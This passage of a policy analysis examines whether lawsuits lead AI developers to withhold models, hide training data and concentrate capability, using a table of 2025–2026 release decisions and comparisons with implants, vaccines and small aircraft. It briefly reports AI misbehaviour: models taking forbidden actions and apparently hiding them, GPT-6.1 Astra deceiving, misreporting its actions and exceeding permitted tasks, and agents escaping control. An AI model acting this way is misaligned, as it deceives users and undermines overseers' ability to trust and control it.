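The 78 million conversations did not disappear either. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a set of conversations that included them, and in May OpenAI told the newspapers that these had been open to their inspection for over a year. The motion does mention some lost search results, but these belonged to the newspapers, whose lawyers had stored them on a machine OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers erased them in November 2024. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a change of settings that the newspapers had requested, and maintains that they only had to run the searches again.

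OpenAI calls the accusations in the motion "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI as deception alleged*. Wang does not appear to have ruled on the motion. In an earlier decision, *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), she found that the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify about Project Giraffe was poorly prepared, and that OpenAI's lawyer had obstructed the questioning with more than 200 objections. She postponed any decision on sanctions.

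As with Meta's research on teenagers, plaintiffs want to use Project Giraffe to show what the company knew. That may discourage other developers from measuring how much their models copy, though hiding those measurements could hurt them more in court.

### Laws that require disclosure

A law that applies to every developer can weaken both reasons for secrecy, because a company that describes its data knows its competitors must do the same. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though developers of older models have until August 2027. On the official template, developers name large public datasets and the websites from which they collected the most text. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material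 and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

Neither law requires a list of individual works, so an author may still be unable to find out whether a developer used her book. Even so, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the California law days before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. xAI tied for the lowest score in the 2025 index, with 14 out of 100.

The effect of the laws is hard to judge. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models scored slightly higher than others, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The researchers finalised their scores by October 2025, only two months after the European duty took effect and before the Californian one did.

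### Who can afford the data

EFF, a digital-rights group, puts the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion and worries that copyright suits will leave AI to companies "with deep pockets". The list of buyers gives this concern some support. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers, according to a licensing advocate quoted in Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would have bankrupted most start-ups, but Anthropic had announced a $13 billion funding round days before the terms became public. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a small company, over a legal search tool in 2020. Ross closed early the next year and blamed the cost of the suit.

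If licences for a full set of training data cost $500 million, a company spending $10 billion on a model could afford them, but a company with $100 million could not enter the market. Publishers might charge small developers less, since they would otherwise earn nothing from them. They would have less reason to do so if a large developer paid them for exclusive rights.

A small developer can avoid licence fees by using text that is free to copy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books and open-source code. The researchers used it to train two models with seven billion parameters, which performed about as well as the first two Llama models of that size trained with similar amounts of computing. But those Llama models date from 2023 and were small even then. Nobody has shown that free text is enough for a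 frontier model, so a newcomer building one would probably need either expensive licences or a court ruling that it can train on copyrighted work without them.

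## What AI developers have done under legal pressure

If lawsuits lead developers to withhold models as well as information, the effect should appear in what they released, restricted and withdrew after plaintiffs began to sue. The table lists important decisions from 2025 and 2026. All the models in it except gpt-oss and Gemma have private weights, and the last column mentions this only where it was a change of policy.

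| Date | Decision | Suits pending against the company | Reason the company gave | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the weights of two gpt-oss models | Copyright | Wider access, including for people who cannot afford private models | Information about training data |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Copyright; the Raines' suit over their son's death | Protecting teenagers | Some content and features on teenagers' accounts |
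| October 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Several over harm to children | Questions from regulators and the press | Access for minors |
| October 2025 | Google removes its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers | Defamation, among others | People who were not developers were asking it factual questions | One form of hosted access |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Nearly a dozen about GPT-4o | Better replacements and few remaining users | Access to one old model |
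| April 2026 | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Copyright | Attackers could exploit its hacking skills | Public access |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark without its weights | Copyright; harm to young users of its social media | Safety, in a 2025 statement about open release in general | Weights |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of Mythos | Copyright | New safeguards made it safe enough | Help with some dangerous requests |
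| June 2026 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Copyright | An order from the US government | All customer access, for 18 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra without its full hacking abilities | Dozens over deaths and injuries; Florida's suit | Attackers could misuse those abilities | Some abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The same | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Public access |
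| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | The same, plus suits by nine more states and four nonprofits | Better at professional work | Nothing new |

### Changes to chatbots

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its chatbots for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) both link the decision to lawsuits and political pressure. The company itself mentioned press reports and questions from regulators. Five months earlier, the Florida district court had let Megan Garcia's main claims against the company proceed.

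Character.AI's decision to stop teenagers from talking to its chatbots is probably the best example of legal pressure leading a company to withdraw access, but it lends little support to the argument that lawsuits concentrate capability in a few firms. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, adults can still use its chatbots, and teenagers did not lose anything that would help them compete with OpenAI.

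OpenAI took milder steps. In September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, it introduced controls that let parents restrict a teenager's account and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. It also began passing some distressed users' conversations to a model that reasons longer before answering. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

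OpenAI added these features without taking ChatGPT off the market, and they are useful in a legal dispute. When the eight states sued in October, OpenAI's spokesperson cited its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states were following an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta, so evidence of reasonable care could be worth a great deal to OpenAI.

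In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI also published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be more than a million people. Lawyers for bereaved families could cite the estimate as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger.

It is harder to tell whether lawsuits led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The announcement does not mention the lawsuits centred on GPT-4o, which Futurism put at nearly a dozen. But OpenAI had already removed the model once, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it after users complained. That removal came before the Raines sued, so OpenAI already had other reasons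 to retire GPT-4o. The lawsuits may have made it less willing to give in to complaints a second time.

OpenAI at first kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. This is consistent with either explanation, because most of the suits concerned people who had used ChatGPT itself.

Google did something similar with Gemma, a family of small models whose weights it publishes. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had fabricated a rape accusation against her and links to news articles about it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck was already suing Google over false statements by its AI, and Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* connects his suit with her complaint. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through the API. According to VentureBeat, Google said it had never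 intended Gemma for consumers and wanted "to prevent confusion".

In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other products. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not repeat the accusation, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent it.

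Here Google withdrew a form of hosted access and left the weights in circulation. If the secrecy argument is right, we would expect a developer under legal pressure to stop publishing weights and offer hosted access instead. Google could not recall the copies people had downloaded, but it could have closed the API. Its choice makes sense if it was mainly worried about the public reading false statements on a Google website.

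### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview matters more for concentration because Anthropic kept this model, its most capable, from the public. Anthropic reports in the system card, which describes the model's training and tests, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These skills help defenders repair software but would also help attackers. Anthropic also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to restrict the model.

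Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, so short-run profit does not seem to be why it restricted the model. Even so, its choice of partners illustrates the worry about concentration, because some of the world's richest companies could use the model months before a start-up could.

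The system card is also hard to reconcile with fear of lawsuits. Anthropic says it had never before published one for a model it was not offering for general sale. In the card, Anthropic admits that its models had, on rare occasions, taken plainly forbidden actions and seemed to hide them, and that it discovered mistakes late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A plaintiff could quote all of this, so a company preoccupied with its legal exposure would probably have published less about a model that the public could not use.

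Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company made this possible by adding filters that send requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these filters cautiously at launch, so some legitimate scientists and security researchers also got the weaker model's answers.

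The filters also cover requests related to distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and uses them to train its own model. These requests do not help anyone attack a power grid or make a virus, so Anthropic's fear of being copied explains this filter better than legal risk does. Distillation requires only hosted access, so a developer that wants to prevent it has to control what people can ask, or who can ask it, as well as keep the weights private.

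OpenAI has treated hacking skills in much the same way. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. On 5 November 2026, the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It also said criminals and groups trying to distill its models were making more attempts to misuse them.

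### Orders from the government

Some restrictions came from the federal government. In late April 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) adds that the government was reportedly concerned about a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied that this was a constraint and said it was talking with the government about adding partners.

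In June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded on 12 June by disabling both models for every customer, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. The order, which cited national security, also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

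The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 around the world (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. No plaintiff was involved in Anthropic's withdrawal of its best model, though a reader who knew only that it happened during a wave of litigation might have blamed the lawsuits.

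### OpenAI's autumn releases

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI faced more suits over deaths and injuries than any other developer, so its releases that season are a useful test. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

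OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to support this decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale and damaged a customer's business, the internal tests would have been evidence that OpenAI knew about the fault. But the fault also made the product worse, since few companies would want an agent that does unauthorised work and then gives a false account of it.

Florida's attorney general asked for an injunction against OpenAI on the same day that OpenAI cancelled a launch. OpenAI is very unlikely to have cancelled it in response to a request made only hours earlier, but it already knew about Florida's suit and California's investigation.

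OpenAI kept releasing other models. It lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September, one day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and describes Sol as nearly as capable as Astra for coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. On 7 October it began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users around the world. Eight states sued a week later. On 26 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates computers.

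California sued on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company ended its September pause in training only after cutting off its most capable models' internet access. The timing of the release is weak evidence on its own of how OpenAI responds to legal pressure, because the company must have planned the release before California sued. But OpenAI had known about the state's investigation for weeks, and it had shown in September that it was willing to cancel a launch.

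Even if fear of liability was the only reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not keep Astra's improvements from the public for long. Customers who expected a new version in October got one between two and seven weeks late. Anthropic kept Mythos-level models from the public for less than three months. The restrictions on hacking skills have lasted longer and may matter more for the concentration of capability.

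### Open models

Some developers have continued to publish model weights. In August 2025, while defending several copyright suits, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, on the grounds that OpenAI could not take back published weights. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

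Meta changed policy more sharply. It published the weights of its main Llama models from 2023 to 2025, then kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026. Copyright litigation is a poor explanation for the change, because Meta published Llama 2, 3 and 4 after Sarah Silverman and other authors had sued it, and withheld Muse Spark's weights after a judge had ruled in its favour on fair use. If fear of the suit had driven the decision, Meta should have become more cautious in 2023 and less cautious after the ruling.

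In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Revenue and competition may have mattered at least as much as safety. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had defended open release partly by saying that Meta did not make money by selling access to models. That argument weakens as models cost more to build, and rivals could use Llama to improve their own products without paying Meta. Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, so it has not given up open release altogether.

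The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of their own models in both years. This fits the view that American lawsuits discourage openness, since American courts have less power over foreign developers. It also fits a commercial explanation, because a company with fewer customers than OpenAI or Google loses fewer sales by giving its models away and may attract developers who would otherwise ignore it. Comparing countries cannot separate these explanations. Meta's change of policy is more informative because the company was under American law throughout.

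### How well liability explains these decisions

Liability probably explains some of the changes to consumer chatbots, although none of the companies gave a lawsuit as its reason. Character.AI and OpenAI made their changes after families had sued, and the changes address the families' complaints. For most developers, altering the product was cheaper than withdrawing it.

Developers usually say they restrict their most powerful models because of the risk of misuse. That concern is hard to distinguish from fear of liability, because victims of misuse can sue. One way to tell them apart is to compare how much different kinds of harm would cost the developer in court. Families who have a relative's ChatGPT conversations can show which company was involved much more easily than victims of a cyberattack can. If developers cared only about damages, we would expect them to restrict chatbots more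 tightly than hacking tools, but they have done roughly the opposite.

This comparison is not conclusive, because a single cyberattack could do enormous damage. A 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion judgment costs a company as much on average as 50 certain settlements of $1 million. But that risk would influence developers only if they believed that victims could trace the attack to them and prove carelessness, and no plaintiff has yet won such a case.

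Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In early 2026, families were suing OpenAI over deaths, while the suits against Anthropic were mainly about copyright. Yet Axios notes that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and that OpenAI adopted a similar system of vetted access for its own models with hacking skills. Since the two companies faced very different lawsuits but restricted access in much the same way, the models' skills are a more likely cause of the restrictions than the lawsuits are.

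| Decision | Explanation that fits best | Part that liability may have played |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on teenagers' use of Character.AI and ChatGPT | Lawsuits and political pressure | Large |
| Removing Gemma from AI Studio | A senator's complaint | Moderate, because of the related defamation suit |
| Retiring GPT-4o | Newer models | Moderate, because OpenAI did not restore it again |
| Limiting the hacking skills of Mythos and Astra | Misuse and, to a lesser extent, copying | Small or moderate |
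| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order | None |
| Keeping Muse Spark's weights private | Revenue, copying and safety | Unknown, but probably not copyright |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Faults in the model | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, and internal documents could change several of them. The best examples of a response to liability are the safety features for children in the first row. Of the examples here, the restrictions on powerful models matter most for concentration, but they have good explanations that do not involve lawsuits.

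### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Admitting that a lawsuit changed a product could help plaintiffs, just as an admission about training data could. If OpenAI had announced it was retiring GPT-4o because the model had harmed people, the families suing the company over deaths could have quoted the announcement to a jury.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff usually cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, companies might leave dangerous products unchanged to avoid creating evidence. The rule covers the improvement itself, but courts have often allowed plaintiffs to use a company's analysis of what went wrong. A cautious lawyer would therefore let OpenAI introduce parental controls but advise it to say only that it wants to help families. California's state courts offer less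 protection because the state's supreme court held in 1974 that a similar rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

Companies also prefer to give reasons that make them look good, and protecting the public sounds better than avoiding paying damages or stopping competitors from copying them. Their stated reasons therefore probably understate both legal and commercial motives. When OpenAI does mention distillation, a commercial concern, it is more convincing than another reference to safety would be.

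A developer lobbying legislators to limit its liability, however, has reason to exaggerate how much lawsuits are holding it back. Its complaints would therefore be no more reliable as evidence of litigation's effects than its silence about lawsuits in a product announcement.

The table also includes only decisions that somebody made public, and better explanations of those decisions would not reveal the others. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to sell it and said why it had changed its mind. A developer that decided early on, because of legal risk, never to offer a model to outsiders might not announce that the model existed.

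### What better evidence would look like

Documents written before a decision would be more useful than explanations published afterwards. If board papers estimated the legal cost of three ways to release a model, and the board chose a less profitable option because of that cost, that would be direct evidence for the second link. It would also help to have an early draft that included publishing the weights and a final plan that did not, if the authors explained the change.

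Plaintiffs could obtain such papers through discovery, but attorney–client privilege often protects the most relevant pages because boards usually learn about legal risk from their lawyers. Outsiders might therefore see the engineers' warnings about misuse and the sales team's forecasts but not the advice about lawsuits, so liability would look less important to them than it was. Former employees may be able to describe in general terms how executives discussed a release, but they cannot freely disclose the lawyers' confidential advice.

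Investigators can also get facts that a company has not announced. California, for example, learned from OpenAI how often agents had escaped control. A state could likewise ask a developer which releases it had cancelled and when.

Financial records would help too. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public for the first time. A company that does so in the United States has to describe its important legal risks to investors. These descriptions tend to list almost everything that could go wrong, so a general warning about lawsuits would mean little. A large sum set aside for a particular group of cases would mean more, especially if the company had set aside nothing for models it kept in-house.

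Another approach is to compare companies that have been sued with similar companies that have not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sued developer used to release its models three months after finishing them and now takes six. If an unsued rival's delay grew from three months to five over the same period, the lawsuits would account for about one of the sued developer's three extra months, and new safety tests or government requests that affected both companies would account for the other two.

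This method could understate the effect of lawsuits, because an unsued company may become more cautious after watching a rival go to court. Another weakness is that plaintiffs do not choose defendants at random. OpenAI has more consumer suits partly because so many people use ChatGPT, and a company with that many users might have added parental controls even without being sued.

Court rulings could provide a cleaner comparison, because they change a company's legal risk without changing its models. If a Florida court dismissed the claims over the university shooting, and developers then loosened restrictions in Florida but not elsewhere, legal risk would be the obvious explanation. Developers could do this with hosted access, which they can vary by location. They couldn't limit published weights to one state, because people can copy them across the border.

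## What happened in other industries when liability rose

AI litigation is too recent to cleanly compare releases before and after a change in legal risk, but in several older industries that risk rose sharply and later fell. Makers of medical implants, childhood vaccines and small aircraft cut back on useful products and blamed lawsuits, and Congress then passed a law for each industry limiting such suits. Economists have also compared research spending between American manufacturers with high liability costs and those with low ones.

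### Medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it until the implants began to break up and patients lost bone around them. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, which had earned DuPont a few thousand dollars in total. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), DuPont faced 651 suits from 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

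In a January 1993 letter reprinted by Galasso and Luo, DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, had stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of material suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that customers cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so.

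Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model of a supplier that sells one material to several industries. Suppose that no implant maker would pay more than $100 for a batch, that demand falls steadily as the price rises, and that the material costs nothing to produce. The most profitable price is then $50. If the supplier expects $40 in legal costs per batch, it raises the price to $70 and sells 40 per cent less. Once the expected legal cost passes $100, no implant maker will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves the implant market and keeps selling to other industries. A supplier that has to charge every industry the same price leaves at a lower expected legal cost, because raising the price would also drive away customers in other industries.

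The economists compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have put off inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants fell by about half, though that estimate is less precise. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

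Implant makers may also have patented less because they feared being sued themselves. But patenting by American firms fell even relative to foreign firms, which faced the same American product liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials abroad. The timing fits the suppliers' withdrawal less well, because patenting began to fall in 1990, two years before Dow Chemical stopped supplying implant makers and three years before DuPont's letter. Some of the early decline must have had another cause, unless inventors saw the shortage coming. By 1995 the gap was about four times as large as in 1990, and the shortage explains that growth better than it explains the early decline.

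On 13 August 1998, President Clinton signed a law protecting the suppliers (The Gray Sheet, *Biomaterials legislation*, 1998). It shields a company that sells raw materials for implants if the materials are not defective and the company has no part in designing or making the device. Four or five years later, American implant patenting had recovered relative to other devices. The law may not be the only cause, since device makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them better legal protection. Patenting never rose above its old level to make up for the shortfall, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

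Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not fully subtract the benefit of avoiding unsafe implants, so the figure does not measure the net harm to society.

### How a model developer resembles DuPont

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI. They expect it where a large company supplies many industries, where its customers are often small firms that would go bankrupt if sued, and where nobody can predict the harm well enough to divide the risk by contract. All three conditions seem to hold when start-ups build medical or legal products on a frontier developer's model.

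If the comparison is right, the developer might keep selling its model but forbid certain uses, such as medical ones. A start-up that had built a diagnostic tool on the model would lose its product, but the number of models on the market would stay the same. Evidence about model releases might therefore not show this kind of withdrawal.

Developers earn little or nothing from the companies that build on their open weights, much as DuPont did from its polymer. Even a small expected legal cost could outweigh that direct revenue, although publishing the weights may have other benefits for the developer. But DuPont could refuse to supply one industry while still supplying another. A developer that publishes weights can forbid medical uses in the licence but can't prevent them, so it may have to choose between publishing for everyone and not publishing.

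Withdrawing open weights would harm existing customers less than withdrawing polymer harmed implant makers, who could stockpile it but would eventually run out. A start-up that has downloaded a model can run it indefinitely, although the model will fall behind newer ones. It can also download a foreign model, much as foreign implant makers turned to suppliers outside the United States. A start-up that relies on hosted access is more vulnerable because the developer can cut it off immediately.

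DuPont also withheld information. In its letter, it told customers not to mention its name in connection with implants, and it allowed only those who bought directly from DuPont under contract to refer to its technical files on the materials. A model developer could similarly refuse to give its test results to companies in risky fields, so those companies would know less about the model they were using.

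The effect on concentration among implant makers was modest. Patenting fell by about 18 to 38 per cent across firm-size groups, and it fell less at the six largest firms than at the rest. Galasso and Luo think the largest firms could more easily protect the remaining suppliers against suits, or find suppliers abroad.

### Suits against device makers

Most AI suits target the company that made the chatbot, not its suppliers. A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), is closer to this situation. It covers 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation over their products.

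While the suits were active, typically for about seven years, a defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product in the same narrow category. Rivals in that category also slowed down, though less. The economists found no effect on the firms' other products and no fall in their patenting. The number of new products recovered about two years after the litigation ended, and devices introduced during or after the suits were safer.

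Companies may have delayed partly because lawyers advise against redesigning a product during a suit, in case plaintiffs use the change against them. OpenAI, however, added parental controls to ChatGPT while it was being sued. It can update a hosted chatbot without an agency's approval, and leaving the chatbot unchanged could expose the company to further suits.

The study also has unusually direct evidence about secrecy. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers file some injury and malfunction reports in a database closed to the public. The database received 5.8 million reports on about 100 kinds of device. Lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but not as the number of hidden reports rose. Keeping incidents private therefore seems to have protected companies from suits.

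This does not show that fear of lawsuits led companies to hide incidents. The FDA set up the system to save its staff time, and industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies used it because it let them file reports in bulk.

### Childhood vaccines

Until the late 1980s, the only legal option for parents who thought a vaccine had injured their child was to sue the manufacturer. NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) describes such suits as expensive and slow. In many of them, parents blamed brain damage on DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. New DPT suits rose from a handful a year around 1980 to more than 200 in 1985.

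The number of companies making vaccines for the American market fell from 26 in 1967 to 3 in 1986, according to *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health*, a post on the pro-vaccination blog Shot of Prevention. The post attributes the decline to legal fees, although the companies won most of their cases. In late 1984, a shortage of DPT vaccine led federal health officials to recommend postponing some booster doses.

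Lawsuits probably do not explain the whole decline. About half of the manufacturers had left by 1977, before the wave of DPT suits. Courts had already held makers of polio vaccine liable for failing to warn patients, so legal risk may have contributed to the earlier exits. But producing vaccines to federal standards was also expensive, and governments bought them in bulk at low prices. The abstract of *The National Childhood Vaccine Act* says only that strict liability "allegedly" raised prices, ended production and reduced innovation.

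The evidence on prices is stronger. A dose of DPT cost well under a dollar in 1982 and more than $11 on the private market in 1986. Lederle, one of the remaining makers, attributed about $8 of its price to liability. A company that can charge that much more has less reason to leave the market. The National Academies listed several policy options, including having the government accept higher prices for the vaccines it bought so that manufacturers could cover their expected legal losses.

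In 1986, Congress created a federal fund to compensate families for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. Families have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. The fund began operating in 1988, and manufacturers' pre-tax prices fell, though the tax offset some of the saving for buyers.

Few manufacturers came back. In the early 2000s about five companies made all the vaccines routinely recommended for American children. If liability had been all that kept others out, the new law should have attracted more. But a company that has closed its factory and lost its specialists cannot easily return, so lawsuits could have caused lasting concentration even though the legal risk later fell.

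The vaccine case provides little evidence that lawsuits cause secrecy. The 1986 law that gave manufacturers more protection from suits also required doctors to report certain injuries after vaccination, which gave the public more information about harm.

### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 private and business aircraft in 1978 but only about 930 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Manufacturers blamed product liability, which they said cost them about $24 million a year in the late 1970s and more than $200 million a year by the mid-1980s. Planes last for decades, so a company could be sued over thousands of aircraft it had sold long before.

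In 1994 Congress barred most suits against makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume production if the law passed, and did so in 1996. By 2000 American shipments had recovered to about 2,800 aircraft.

Liability doesn't fully explain the collapse, because almost nine-tenths of the decline came before legal costs peaked. Shipments had already dropped to about 2,700 by 1983. The early 1980s also brought a recession, high interest rates and expensive fuel, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes that did much the same job as new ones. But manufacturers and their insurers may have raised prices early because they expected more suits, and Cessna's decision to stop in 1986 fits the legal explanation.

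The recovery is also hard to attribute to the law. A plane built in 1996 would not pass the 18-year limit until 2014, so the law did little to reduce the expected legal cost of selling it. The law immediately freed manufacturers from claims over old planes, but they had faced those claims whether or not they built new ones, so in theory this should not have affected their decision to build. In practice, the savings may have helped companies finance new production or made insurers more willing to cover them. The strong economy of the late 1990s may also have contributed to the recovery. Shipments still remained far below their 1978 level.

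Concentration in aircraft manufacturing both rose and fell. Established manufacturers retreated in the 1980s, while more people built their own planes from kits. Kit sellers were better placed than Cessna to argue that they had not made the finished aircraft. The largest firms' withdrawal left room for Cirrus, which started with kits, delivered its first factory-built plane in 1999 and became a leading manufacturer.

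Manufacturers could not easily keep crashes secret, because federal investigators examined them. The 1994 law also gave manufacturers a reason to be open with the aviation regulator, since it does not protect those that knowingly withheld required safety information.

### Manufacturing in general

The industries above attracted attention because something went wrong, so they may make liability seem to lead to withdrawal more often than it does. *Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the early 1980s with the share of their sales they spent on research.

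Firms with higher liability costs did more research, up to a moderate level of liability. At the average level, those costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. At very high levels, the effect became negative. The association was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were trying to design safer products.

But causation could also run the other way, because a firm that introduces many new products may have to pay more for insurance. The study also does not rule out withdrawal, since a company could spend more on research and still sell less of what it developed. It did not measure secrecy or concentration.

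Viscusi gives an example of legal costs high enough to end a product. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending four suits over the Copper-7, a contraceptive device. It won all four, but the device brought in only $11 million a year in sales, so Searle stopped selling it. A product with sales of $1 billion could have absorbed the same expense.

### Which lessons apply to AI

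None of these cases clearly shows lawsuits causing withdrawal, secrecy and concentration together.

| Case | Withdrawal of products | Secrecy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials for implants | Strong evidence | DuPont restricted its technical files | Fewer suppliers, with the largest implant makers hurt least |
| Suits against device makers | Fewer new products, temporarily | Hidden incident reports did not lead to more suits | Not measured |
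| Childhood vaccines | Likely, but not the only cause | No clear evidence | Large and lasting, but partly from other causes |
| Small aircraft | Disputed | No clear evidence | Old firms retreated and new ones later entered |
| Manufacturing in general | Not measured, but research fell at very high liability | Not measured | Not measured |

Profit margins matter in most of the cases. DuPont and Searle gave up products that earned little compared with the cost of defending them. A frontier developer probably earns too much from its main hosted models to give them up. It has more reason to give up users who bring in little money and many lawsuits, as Character.AI did with minors. It may also stop publishing open weights, unless publishing them helps it sell something else.

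AI changes much faster than these industries did. Implant patenting took four or five years to recover after the 1998 law, and a typical mass suit over a device lasted about seven years. An AI developer that held back new models for that long would lose most of its customers to rivals, so competition makes a long withdrawal less likely. Anthropic, for example, soon released a public version of Mythos.

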